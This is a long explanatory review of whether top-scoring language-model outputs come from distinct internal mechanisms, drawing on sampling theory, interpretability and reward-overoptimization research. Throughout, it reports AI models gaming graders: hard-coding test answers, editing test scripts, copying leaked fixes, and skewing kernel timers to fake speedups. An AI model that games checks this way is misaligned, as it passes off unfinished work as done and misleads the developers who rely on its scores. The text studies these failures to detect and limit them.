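# Are the highest-reward model outputs produced by a different internal mechanism?

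## What does the question ask, and what would count as a different mechanism?

A large language model writes an answer by computing probabilities for the next piece of text, sampling one piece, and repeating until the answer is complete. A thousand runs on one prompt can therefore give a thousand different answers, a few of them far better than the rest. Developers score such answers automatically, keep the best ones, and train models to produce more like them. It is an open question whether a model produces those few best answers through more of its ordinary competence or through a different computation that happens to score well. Nobody seems to have compared the internals of top-scoring and ordinary outputs across the whole range of scores, so the evidence comes from related work on sampling, cheating and the internals of networks.

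In a coding task, a model might read a bug report from a public software project and write 1,000 candidate programs, each scored by a set of tests. The program with the best score may be a real fix that the model worked out, or a copy of the project's published fix that appeared in the model's training data. It may also leave the bug in place and return the expected values when it detects the test inputs. All three would pass the tests, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

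Both shortcuts are real. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter anyway and placed it in roughly the right release of the web framework Django. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) deliberately makes it possible to write code that recognises the tests. An agent can write the expected answers into its solution, have the solution read them from the test file, or edit the testing script. The benchmark also withholds up to ten tests per problem without telling the agent, and a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is treated as suspect.

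### Policies, graders and rewards

A *policy* is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Given the bug report, it assigns every possible program some probability. The *grader*, here the test suite, gives each output a score, called the *reward*. The *intended task* is what the developer wanted, a working fix, which the tests measure imperfectly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes R(x, y) for how well output y does the intended task on prompt x, and R̂(x, y) for the score the grader returns. Selection and training use only R̂. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, defines *reward hacking* as earning high reward without completing the intended task.

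Developers use reward in two main ways. *Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, so the coding example is best-of-1,000. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts many tasks that a program can check, and after each batch the training algorithm changes the weights to make the high-reward outputs more likely.

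As Wahi points out, best-of-n can only return something the policy already samples, whereas training can make a rare output common. For example, a program with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws, but training can make the same program common. Step-by-step selection in agents, which are models that act over many steps, falls between the two. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a second model choose among four or eight candidate actions at every step. Each chosen action becomes part of what the agent reads next, so the selection influences the rest of the attempt without changing the weights.

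### Looking inside the network

For each token (a word or fragment of a word), every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *mechanism* is the internal computation that causes an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the way activations, the units within them and the operations on them are organised to produce a behaviour. One such unit is a *feature*, a direction in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "this file contains tests". A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that carries out a computation. In the coding example, a circuit might find an expected value in the test file and copy it into the program.

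Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units of study. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where D is the dictionary and z holds the weights, nearly all of which are zero. Applying the autoencoder to the 1,000 runs would show which features were active while the model wrote each program.

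A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. One could train a probe to predict, when the model is halfway through writing a program, whether the finished code will recognise the tests. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

Causal claims need an intervention. *Steering* adds a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, to see how behaviour changes. *Activation patching* swaps in activations from a different run. By the usual standard, a circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit alone reproduces it. Real circuits seldom meet both conditions while staying small. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour. They add that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single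 token, and a program has hundreds or thousands of tokens. Present tools therefore usually can't show cleanly that two whole programs "came from different circuits".

### Three meanings of "highest reward"

"Highest-reward model outputs" can refer to the best of many samples for one prompt. This gives the cleanest comparison, because the weights and prompt are constant. Apart from rounding differences, the network's activations on the bug report are the same in all 1,000 runs, and the runs differ only once sampling picks different tokens. If an unusual mechanism produced the best program, it must have become active after that point, perhaps because one run happened to begin a sentence about where the tests are kept.

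A model can produce shortcuts without being trained towards them. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), a model wrote kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, and two of them passed the correctness check without doing the required computation. The check allowed a fixed absolute error, so an output of all zeros would pass whenever the correct values were smaller than that error. Both kernels came from ordinary sampling, with no optimisation pressure.

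"Highest reward" can also mean the best outputs across many prompts. Many of the top outputs then come from easy or leaked tasks, and any difference in activations between top and middle outputs may only reflect different bug reports. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are an example of this across-task comparison. They differ from other tasks, but they provide little evidence about how a successful run differs from a failed run on the same task.

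Finally, the phrase can mean whatever a model produces after reward training has changed its weights. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of outputs that passed the tests rose during training from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. That case is extreme, and rising reward more often mixes real improvement with growing exploitation, in proportions affected by the quality of the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against a weak grader sharply raised the scores that grader gave, while a reference panel's scores levelled off. With a stronger grader, the two sets of scores stayed close together.

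### When the reward is only pass or fail

The simplest grader for code, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), returns 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 otherwise. If 300 of the 1,000 programs pass, they all tie for the highest reward. We would then study what kinds of programs are in that group.

The share of accepted outputs that are hacks depends on the tests and on how the model was trained. In the *Verifier Errors in RLVR* experiment, hacks made up 56.2% of accepted outputs before reinforcement learning and 97.8% afterwards. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) raises the share to 100% by altering tests to contradict the written specification, so that any pass implies a shortcut.

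A grader that is too strict can also skew the set. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and found that 35.5% of them had tests that required specific implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. On such a task, a correct fix fails unless it happens to match those details, while a recalled copy of the original fix passes. Recall could therefore be rare among the 1,000 programs and still account for most of the passes. The wider problem of faulty tasks also affects newer benchmarks. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended, are broken.

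With a graded reward, there are again distinct highest-scoring outputs. The reward can be the share of tests passed, as in *ProgramBench* (2026), where a secondary measure credits programs that pass at least 95% of them. It can also be speed, which has no obvious ceiling, though extreme speed scores deserve suspicion. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) sometimes reported speedups above 1,000 times in early runs and traced them to the benchmark's reuse of inputs. When a learned model scores the answers, best-of-n sampling can be viewed as a competition between the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers, as in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026).

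### Three candidate answers

The simplest answer is that a top output comes from the same computation as the others, working better. Suppose a fix takes ten steps and the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. About 1 in 1,000 programs would then get all ten right. Those programs would stand out even though the same mechanism produced the rest.

Another possibility is that the model already has several strategies and the reward selects one. A *mixture model* describes such a policy as a set of component strategies, each used with some probability. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) gives behavioural evidence that one model can contain several strategies. On the DeepSWE benchmark, coding agents attempted to exploit leaked solutions in 55.5% to 89.1% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers added an instruction to solve the problem independently, the range fell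 to between 0.9% and 10.3%, while single-attempt pass rates changed by only −5.6 to +4.7 percentage points. The weights had not changed, so both strategies must already have been available. The researchers did not examine activations, so the experiment does not show how much internal machinery the two strategies share.

The last candidate is a new computation that reward training has built. It can apply only where training has changed the weights, because best-of-n builds nothing. The three answers lead to different expectations:

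| Candidate answer | What one would see in activations | What one would see under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation, working better | Top and ordinary programs use the same features and circuits. Differences are of degree and change smoothly with reward. | Damaging the shared circuit lowers rewards across the board. No single direction switches off the top scores alone. |
| Existing strategy, selected | Runs fall into groups. Features for the test file or the published fix are active in one group and quiet in the other, and they also occur in some low-scoring runs and in the model before reward training. | Suppressing those features removes one group's high scores and spares the rest. Strengthening them turns ordinary runs into shortcut runs. |
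| New computation, built by training | The trained model has a feature or circuit with no counterpart in the earlier model. | Removing it takes the behaviour away. Steering the earlier model does not bring the behaviour out. |

Evidence for a newly built computation is the hardest to get. Training can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and the dictionary methods used to compare two models cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Barez and colleagues advise treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses. More than one answer can also apply, as when training first makes an old shortcut more frequent and then refines it. The *Verifier Errors in RLVR* result looks at least partly like selection, because the starting model already produced many hacks.

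### Differences that do not settle the matter

A *strategy* is a way of getting reward, described by what the output does. Solving, recalling and cheating are strategies, and two of them may run on largely the same circuits. To write a list of expected test values into a program, a model has to track variable names, close brackets and copy strings from earlier in the text, just as it does when it writes an honest fix. The distinctive part may be a small circuit that decides what to copy, or there may be no distinctive part. The all-zeros kernels don't require a cheating circuit, because a botched attempt at honest code could produce the same output. Conversely, Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behaviour may implement radically different computations, and that the components behind an ability can change during training while the ability stays. A claim that two mechanisms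 differ should therefore specify the level of detail, since the model's activations differ somewhere between any two programs it writes, while at the coarsest level every output comes from the same network. A workable test is whether different parts of the network are causally necessary for the reward.

An unusual input or output also doesn't show that the mechanism is unusual. A bug report in an obscure programming language may set off routine processing, while a fix the model recalls from memory can be clean professional code that looks like any other. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the mechanistic anomaly detection research programme, Neyman (2023) described a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to, and so got its reward for the wrong reason. Neyman asks whether a model gets high reward on a new input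 for a different set of reasons than on data where its behaviour is trusted.

An output can earn high reward for a different reason and still be legitimate. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write faster kernels, with speed as the reward. One kernel had to multiply a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The model scaled each row directly instead of doing the full multiplication, which cut the work from the order of N²M operations to NM and made the kernel 64 times faster. In the same project, the model also learned to open extra processing streams that made the timer inaccurate, so it reported an 18-fold speedup although the code ran no faster. The legitimate optimization scored higher than the cheat, and both would stand out from ordinary attempts.

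People and models that review code have the same difficulty. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two language models acting as judges agreed that six fast kernels were reward hacks, but manual review cleared two of them as standard specialisation for known input sizes. Whether recall counts as honest work depends on the definition. Gui counts a fix reproduced from training memory as honest work because the knowledge was in the model before the run. OpenAI treats the same behaviour as contamination that makes a score meaningless as a measure of ability. Finding an internal signature of recall would not settle that disagreement.

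## What does probability theory predict about the extreme tail?

A strategy that a model rarely uses can still produce most of the outputs in the *tail*, meaning those whose reward is above some high threshold. We can predict whether it does from how often the model uses the strategy and how the strategy's rewards compare with those of ordinary attempts, without looking inside the network.

### How a rare strategy can fill the tail

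Suppose a model exploits the grader in a fraction ε of its outputs and makes an ordinary attempt in the rest. Let E(t) be the probability that an exploit scores above a threshold t, and O(t) the same probability for an ordinary attempt. Out of all outputs, a fraction εE(t) are exploits that score above t, and a fraction (1 − ε)O(t) are ordinary attempts that do. Bayes' rule then gives the share of exploits among the outputs above t:

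P(exploit | reward > t) = εE(t) / [εE(t) + (1 − ε)O(t)]

The fraction ε is the same at every threshold, so exploits' share of the outputs above t changes only if the ratio E(t)/O(t) changes. If the exploits' tail falls off more slowly than the ordinary tail, the ratio keeps growing and exploits eventually make up most of those outputs, however small ε is.

For example, suppose 99% of outputs are ordinary attempts, whose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are exploits, whose scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. About 0.13% of ordinary attempts score above 3, compared with 16% of exploits. In 100,000 outputs, about 134 ordinary attempts and 159 exploits would score above 3, so exploits would be 54% of the outputs above that score.

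| Threshold | Exploits with mean 2, standard deviation 1 | Exploits with mean 0, standard deviation 2 | Exploits with mean 2, standard deviation 1, capped at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| 3 | 54% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 0% |

Exploits can make up most of the highest-scoring outputs even if their average score is no higher. In the middle column, exploits and ordinary attempts have the same average score, but exploit scores vary twice as much, as they might for a risky trick that usually either fails badly or works very well. These exploits make up 88% of outputs scoring above 4 and 99.5% of those above 5, compared with 98% above 5 for the exploits with the higher mean. A developer who compared only average scores would see no difference between these exploits and ordinary attempts.

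The last column shows the opposite case. If exploits can earn at most 1.5, none appear among the highest-reward outputs, although exploits still earn more than ordinary attempts on average. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a real shortcut with a ceiling. The researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite slow C++ programs and set the reward to the speedup, with zero for incorrect programs. Copying the input unchanged is safe but earns exactly 1. Before training, 23.5% of the model's outputs were correct but no faster than the input, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Every output with a reward above 1 therefore came from that 2.1%, and none was a plain copy.

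The winner of best-of-n usually comes from roughly the top 1/n of the distribution, so the threshold that matters depends on n. In the example with N(2,1) exploits, a batch of 1,000 outputs contains about ten exploits, and one of them wins about 65% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a change confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n is around 1/δ. Finding no exploits among the winners at n = 1,000 therefore doesn't show that n = 1,000,000 is safe.

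A strategy can also lose at small n and win at large n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives an approximate formula for the crossover between correct and incorrect answers when both have normally distributed scores. If correct answers have the higher mean μ_c but the smaller standard deviation σ_c, the best incorrect answer catches up at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

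where μ_w and σ_w describe the incorrect answers. With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5, it is only about 7. The researchers then scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct answers had higher mean scores, while incorrect answers often had larger variance, so the crossover is a practical concern. An incorrect answer isn't necessarily an exploit, though. It may be an honest mistake that the reward model failed to notice.

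### Pass/fail rewards and task difficulty

With a pass/fail grader there is no higher threshold to move to, and the difficulty of the task takes over the role of t. Suppose again that 1% of outputs exploit the grader, and that exploits always pass. If honest attempts succeed with probability h, the share of exploits among passes is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99h)

Exploits are about 2.5% of passes when h is 40% and 91% when h is 0.1%, even though the model cheats equally often in both cases. Exploits and honest solutions contribute equally when h is about 1%, the same as the rate of exploits. *ImpossibleBench* alters its tests so that h is zero and every pass is an exploit.

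So the same model's top outputs can be produced differently on one task but not on another, and a benchmark average can hide this. If h is 40% on half the tasks and 0.1% on the other half, exploits make up just under 5% of all passes, because nearly all passes come from the easy tasks. A developer who inspected a random sample of passes would conclude that cheating is rare, even though almost every success on the hard tasks would be a cheat. Developers also tend to cite successes on hard tasks as evidence of new ability.

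The calculation assumes that the exploit rate ε doesn't depend on difficulty. A model that turns to shortcuts after honest attempts fail would have a higher ε on hard tasks, which would raise the share of exploits further. If the exploit also becomes harder on those tasks, that would lower the share. The same arithmetic limits the precision of any detector, because precision depends on how many honest passes there are for each exploit.

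### When one part of the reward accounts for the total

A mixture describes outputs that use one strategy or another. A reward can also be a sum of parts present in every output, such as the true quality of the work plus the grader's error. When such a sum is extreme, the shape of the parts' tails determines whether all the parts are somewhat high or one part is responsible.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0. It is *light-tailed*, like the normal, if that probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. When two independent N(0,1) parts add up to 8, both are usually fairly high. The density of a normal part at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the split 8 + 0 has relative density e^(−32) and the split 4 + 4 has e^(−16), which makes the even split about nine million times more likely.

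Now take two independent parts that each exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. A given part exceeds 100 with probability one in a million, while both exceed 50 with probability (1/125,000)², or about one in 16 billion. A total above 100 therefore almost always comes from one huge part and one ordinary part. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*, call this the *catastrophe principle*. When the parts are light-tailed, many of them have to be high together to produce an extreme total, which is called the *conspiracy principle*.

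The conspiracy pattern fits the idea that a top output comes from the usual computation working better. The ten-step bug fix involves a product of probabilities, but it is similar in that every step has to go right. Under the catastrophe pattern, one would look for a single cause. If the heavy-tailed part is the grader's error, that cause is unrelated to the quality of the work. It might be a deliberate exploit or a program that happened to trigger a bug in the grader.

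### Does the best-scoring output have high quality?

Experiments had already shown that selecting for higher reward can reduce quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the term *overoptimization* for the point at which raising a learned reward model's score starts to harm the true objective. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they compared a "proxy" reward model with a "gold" one that stood in for the true objective. Overoptimization occurred with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods.

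In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when selecting for reward stops improving quality at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. Two of their theorems concern the average quality of outputs with a reward above t, as t goes to infinity. Keeping only outputs with a reward above t is a simplified form of best-of-n, with a larger n corresponding to a higher t.

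Their result for heavy-tailed errors needs four assumptions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. For independent copies X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2. In other words, the sum exceeds a large x about as often as one of the two copies does alone.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, so that t^p P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p > 1.

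Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows, so the outputs with the very highest rewards are on average about as good as random ones. The proof uses the catastrophe principle, which says that a huge total nearly always comes from a huge X. The tail of X is so flat that the exact value of V hardly affects the chance of reaching t, so knowing that an output reached t reveals almost nothing about its quality.

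The outcome reverses when errors are light-tailed. Suppose X and V are independent, P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to 0, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit. Then the average quality of outputs with reward above t grows without bound as t increases. Large errors become rare so quickly that a very high reward has to include high quality.

Kwa and colleagues checked these limits by simulating best-of-n for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials. They drew quality from a normal or mildly heavy-tailed distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and gave most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1. Most of the ordinary variation in reward therefore came from quality. With normal errors, the winner's quality rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose at first and then declined. In five of those six cases, the decline began when n was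 around 100 to 1,000. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never noticeably improved quality.

They also trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat too many uses of "the". Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the reward passed one billion. The heavy-tailed part of the reward corresponded to a separate strategy in this case, but only because the experimenters had designed the error that way.

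Real graders may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha's scores looked approximately normal on samples from ordinary language models. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the theory would predict no overoptimization, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In their example, quality comes from N(0,1) and the grader makes normally distributed errors, but only on outputs with quality between −1 and 1. The extreme rewards then all go to mediocre outputs, and the average quality of the highest-reward outputs returns to 0, even though quality and errors are both light-tailed.

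Gui and colleagues extend this analysis to true rewards with an upper limit, such as correct or incorrect. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the best possible quality for independent normal errors. It levels off below the maximum for Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, and eventually returns to the average quality of a random output for heavy-tailed errors. In simulations up to n = 512, quality visibly declined for strongly heavy-tailed errors. It did not visibly decline for Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, which are close to normal, although the theory predicts a decline at some larger n.

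They also prove that normally distributed errors can make best-of-n do worse than random choice if the errors vary most on poor outputs. This case resembles the risky exploits in the middle column of the table. In one simulation where best-of-n failed this way, the grader's ranking accuracy was still 0.83, so good average accuracy does little to prevent failure among the highest-scoring outputs.

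Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare on real data. Across 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, the failures occurred only in code generation. In a separate test on MATH-500, a set of math problems, they gave one reward model only the answers, without the questions. The share of winners that were correct peaked at n = 4 and fell by about 6 percentage points by n = 256. When the model was also given the questions, there was no statistically supported decline. This evidence is reassuring about learned reward models at moderate n, but the 65 combinations had only 32 responses per prompt. Their result about the top 1/n implies that a pool of 32 cannot reveal an exploit that appears once in 1,000 outputs.

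### How far can selection go wrong at a fixed n?

The limits above let the threshold grow forever. At a fixed n, best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. Training has no such cap, even with the usual penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the original. Suppose the original policy produces some output once in a billion times, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.013, because it averages over all outputs and this one is still uncommon. If the output earned a reward of a million, the average reward would rise by a thousand. Best-of-1,000 would select the same output about once in a million attempts.

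Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) bound the expected gain in reward from best-of-n in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They assume that the probability of a reward beyond t is at most 2exp(−(t/K)^θ) for a constant K. The tail is similar to a normal distribution's when θ = 2, exponential when θ = 1, and heavy when θ is below 1. The expected gain is then at most of order (log n)^(1/θ). Going from n = 1,000 to n = 1,000,000 doubles log n, so the bound grows by a factor of about 1.4 when θ = 2 and about 4 when θ = 1/2. They conclude that best-of-n avoids a severe failure that training with a KL penalty can suffer, in which the reward grows without limit while the penalty stays close to zero.

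The bound doesn't contradict Catastrophic Goodhart, because it concerns the reward, not the true quality. If the error has θ = 1/2 and the quality has a much lighter tail, the winner's reward grows slowly and almost all of that growth eventually comes from error, so both results hold. The bound doesn't cover the Student-t, lognormal and Lévy errors in the simulation by Kwa and colleagues, whose tails are too heavy for any θ. It limits how much reward an exploit can get at a given n, but not how often the highest-reward output is an exploit.

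### Limiting the tail, or training towards it

A *quantilizer* limits how often rare strategies win. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. Instead of taking the best output, a quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted base distribution by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property as

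Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

where D(a) is the base probability of an action a and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. If the base policy uses a strategy once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses it at most once in 10,000 times. The same reasoning limits expected harm. With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

In the example with N(2,1) exploits, a quantilizer would pick an exploit about 7.5% of the time with q = 0.1 and about 32% of the time with q = 0.01, compared with 65% for best-of-1,000. This protection depends on exploits being rare to begin with. The coding agents in *Shortcutting the Fix* attempted to use leaked solutions in more than half of cases. At that rate, the quantilizer's upper bound on the probability of an exploit, 1/q times the base rate, is above 1 for both values of q and so provides no protection.

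Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that picks the best of four actions at each of ten steps can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Carey adds that the performance guarantee is strongest when the reward overstates true performance, and that quantilizing can be worse than simple imitation or optimization when the reward understates it. In Carey's three simulated control tasks, quantilizers always achieved more of the true goal than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward, but on two of the three they did somewhat worse than imitating the demonstrations.

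Some recent training methods deliberately do the opposite and increase the probability of rare, high rewards. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, this equals the area under the curve p(τ), the probability that an output scores above τ. Ramasubramanian and colleagues instead maximise

∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ

The logarithm gives each threshold a weight of 1/p(τ) in the training update, so thresholds the model rarely reaches count for more. The update also equals the sum of the best-of-k updates over every k, each weighted by 1/k. In practice, the method divides one unit of credit at each threshold among the outputs that exceed it. If one of 16 outputs scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.3, the top output receives 33 times as much credit as each of the others before centring, although its reward is only three times as high.

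On the C++ task, two standard methods that maximise average reward learned to copy the input, and the best of 1,024 samples was no faster than the original program. With the tail-based objective, the best of 1,024 samples was 7.7 times faster on average. Copying can't make a program faster, so optimising for the tail moved the model away from it. The researchers measured speed in a simulator to prevent timing noise from creating false speedups. If the model could fool the grader into giving a very high score, the same objective would amplify that exploit instead.

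The pass/fail version has the same risk. Its objective is the logarithm of the pass rate, which weights each pass by one over that rate. In the earlier example, a pass on the hard task would get about 37 times the weight of a pass on the easy one, and 91% of the passes on the hard task are exploits.

### What the scores cannot reveal

All these calculations assume that an exploit exists and assign it a probability, ε, and a distribution of scores. If ε is zero, Bayes' rule gives an exploit share of zero at every threshold. The calculations therefore show when a second component would dominate the tail, but not whether a model has one.

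The shape of the score distribution can't show whether the highest-scoring outputs come from a different mechanism. A Student-t distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, so a good fit to a mixture doesn't mean that the model switches between strategies. A single process can also produce a heavy tail. If a program's speed depends on many independent improvements that multiply together, the speedups are approximately lognormal, and a few will be enormous even if the method never changes. Conversely, if an exploit and an honest solution have the same score distribution, the exploit makes up the same share ε of outputs above every threshold, and the scores can't be used to tell the two apart. Researchers need other evidence to find out whether a policy contains separate strategies, such as experiments on models deliberately built as mixtures.

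## Do language models choose among separate strategies?

The Bayes calculation treats a policy as a set of strategies, each with some chance of being used. This simplifies the mathematics, but a neural network need not contain separate strategies or anything that picks between them. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such mixtures to see how they would behave. They taught language models several strategies, trained the models further for reward, and measured which strategies remained.

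### How reward training changes a mixture

They write the policy as

π_w(y|x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y|x)

where x is the prompt, y is the output, π_i is strategy i and w_i is the probability of using it. The weights come from a *softmax*, w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j), which turns any list of numbers η into positive weights that sum to 1. In their toy model, training changes only η and leaves the strategies themselves alone. If strategy i earns r_i on average and the whole policy earns R̄, gradient ascent changes η_i at the rate

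w_i (r_i − R̄)

Strategies that earn more than the average gain weight, and a strategy that the model rarely uses changes slowly.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this has two effects. Under *concentration*, every strategy with less than the highest average reward eventually loses all its weight. Under *amplification*, if two strategies tie for the highest average reward, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead. Suppose a model uses two equally good strategies 40% and 20% of the time, and a strategy that always fails the other 40%. By the time the failing strategy is down to 1%, the other two are at about 88% and 11%. Their ratio has grown from 2 to 8 even though their average rewards are equal.

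Concentration depends on average reward, so this kind of training would not favour risky exploits that average no more reward than honest attempts, even though those exploits dominate best-of-n at large n.

The outcome also depends on the optimizer. The *natural gradient* rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. This gives the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory, in which w_i itself changes at the rate w_i(r_i − R̄). Equally good strategies then keep their original ratio, so the example would end near 66% and 33%. Starting rare also delays a better strategy less. With two strategies, the better one takes about nine times as long to reach half the outputs from 0.1% as from 1% under the ordinary gradient, but only 1.5 times as long under the natural gradient.

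### Alice and Bob

The main experiment used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model from Google, and multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Each question was labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appeared under both labels. The researchers wrote transcripts for two strategies, "Alice" and "Bob", with each transcript giving the strategy's name. Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, and Bob does the reverse. After learning to imitate 1,500 of these transcripts, the model used each name about half the time. When the researchers began its response with one of the names, it followed that strategy.

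They then applied reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of either name. The model came to choose Alice almost every time. Averaged over five training runs, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on B.

Training changed how often the model acted as Alice or as Bob. Lost ability can't explain the fall in accuracy on B, because the model still answered the same questions when they were labeled A. Its accuracy on A was close to the original Gemma's 65.1%, and on B it refused rather than answering incorrectly. Training on B instead of A had the opposite effect, selecting Bob and reducing accuracy on A to zero.

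Accuracy on A should roughly double when Alice's share doubles, but it rose by only about half. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to measuring accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token and so exaggerates small imbalances between the names. In preliminary tests with ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as the mixture equation predicts for a strategy that is right 60% of the time and whose weight goes from a half to one.

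The result held up when the researchers changed the set-up:

- With Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on the untrained label fell to zero in every run. It also did so when A and B were two different question sets instead of two labels on the same questions.
- In another version, the strategies differed in the language of their reasoning and gave no names. One reasoned in English and answered on A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered on B. After training on B, the model always reasoned in Chinese on B, but on A it occasionally went back to English and, rarely, answered correctly.
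- A larger version had six labels and 20 strategies, each of which answered on three labels and refused on the rest. Training on A, D and F drove the one strategy that answered on all three to a probability of 1. Nine of its rivals answered on two of the three training labels, so the contest was not simply between a strategy that worked and others that didn't.

The occasional English reasoning departs slightly from the equation, in which the weights w_i are the same for every prompt. A better description would let the weights depend on the prompt, as w_i(x).

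A further experiment labelled questions by year and used strategies that refused every question after a cutoff year. The strategy with a 2026 cutoff made up only 5% of the initial transcripts, but it accounted for 96% of choices after training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions. The first round of training also gave some evidence of amplification. The 2025 and 2026 strategies tied for the best reward in that round because both answer 2025 questions. The 2025 strategy was three times as common as the 2026 strategy in the initial transcripts, and after that round it had 81% of choices, more than four times the 2026 strategy's share.

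### Strategies that nobody planted

The researchers wrote these strategies themselves and gave them visible markers. They call the set-up artificial and found it hard to remove all the simplifications at once. The experiments therefore show that reward training can select among separate strategies if a model has them, but not that ordinary models have them. Commercial training is also much larger in scale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks, which leaves far more room for training to change the strategies themselves as well as how often the model uses them.

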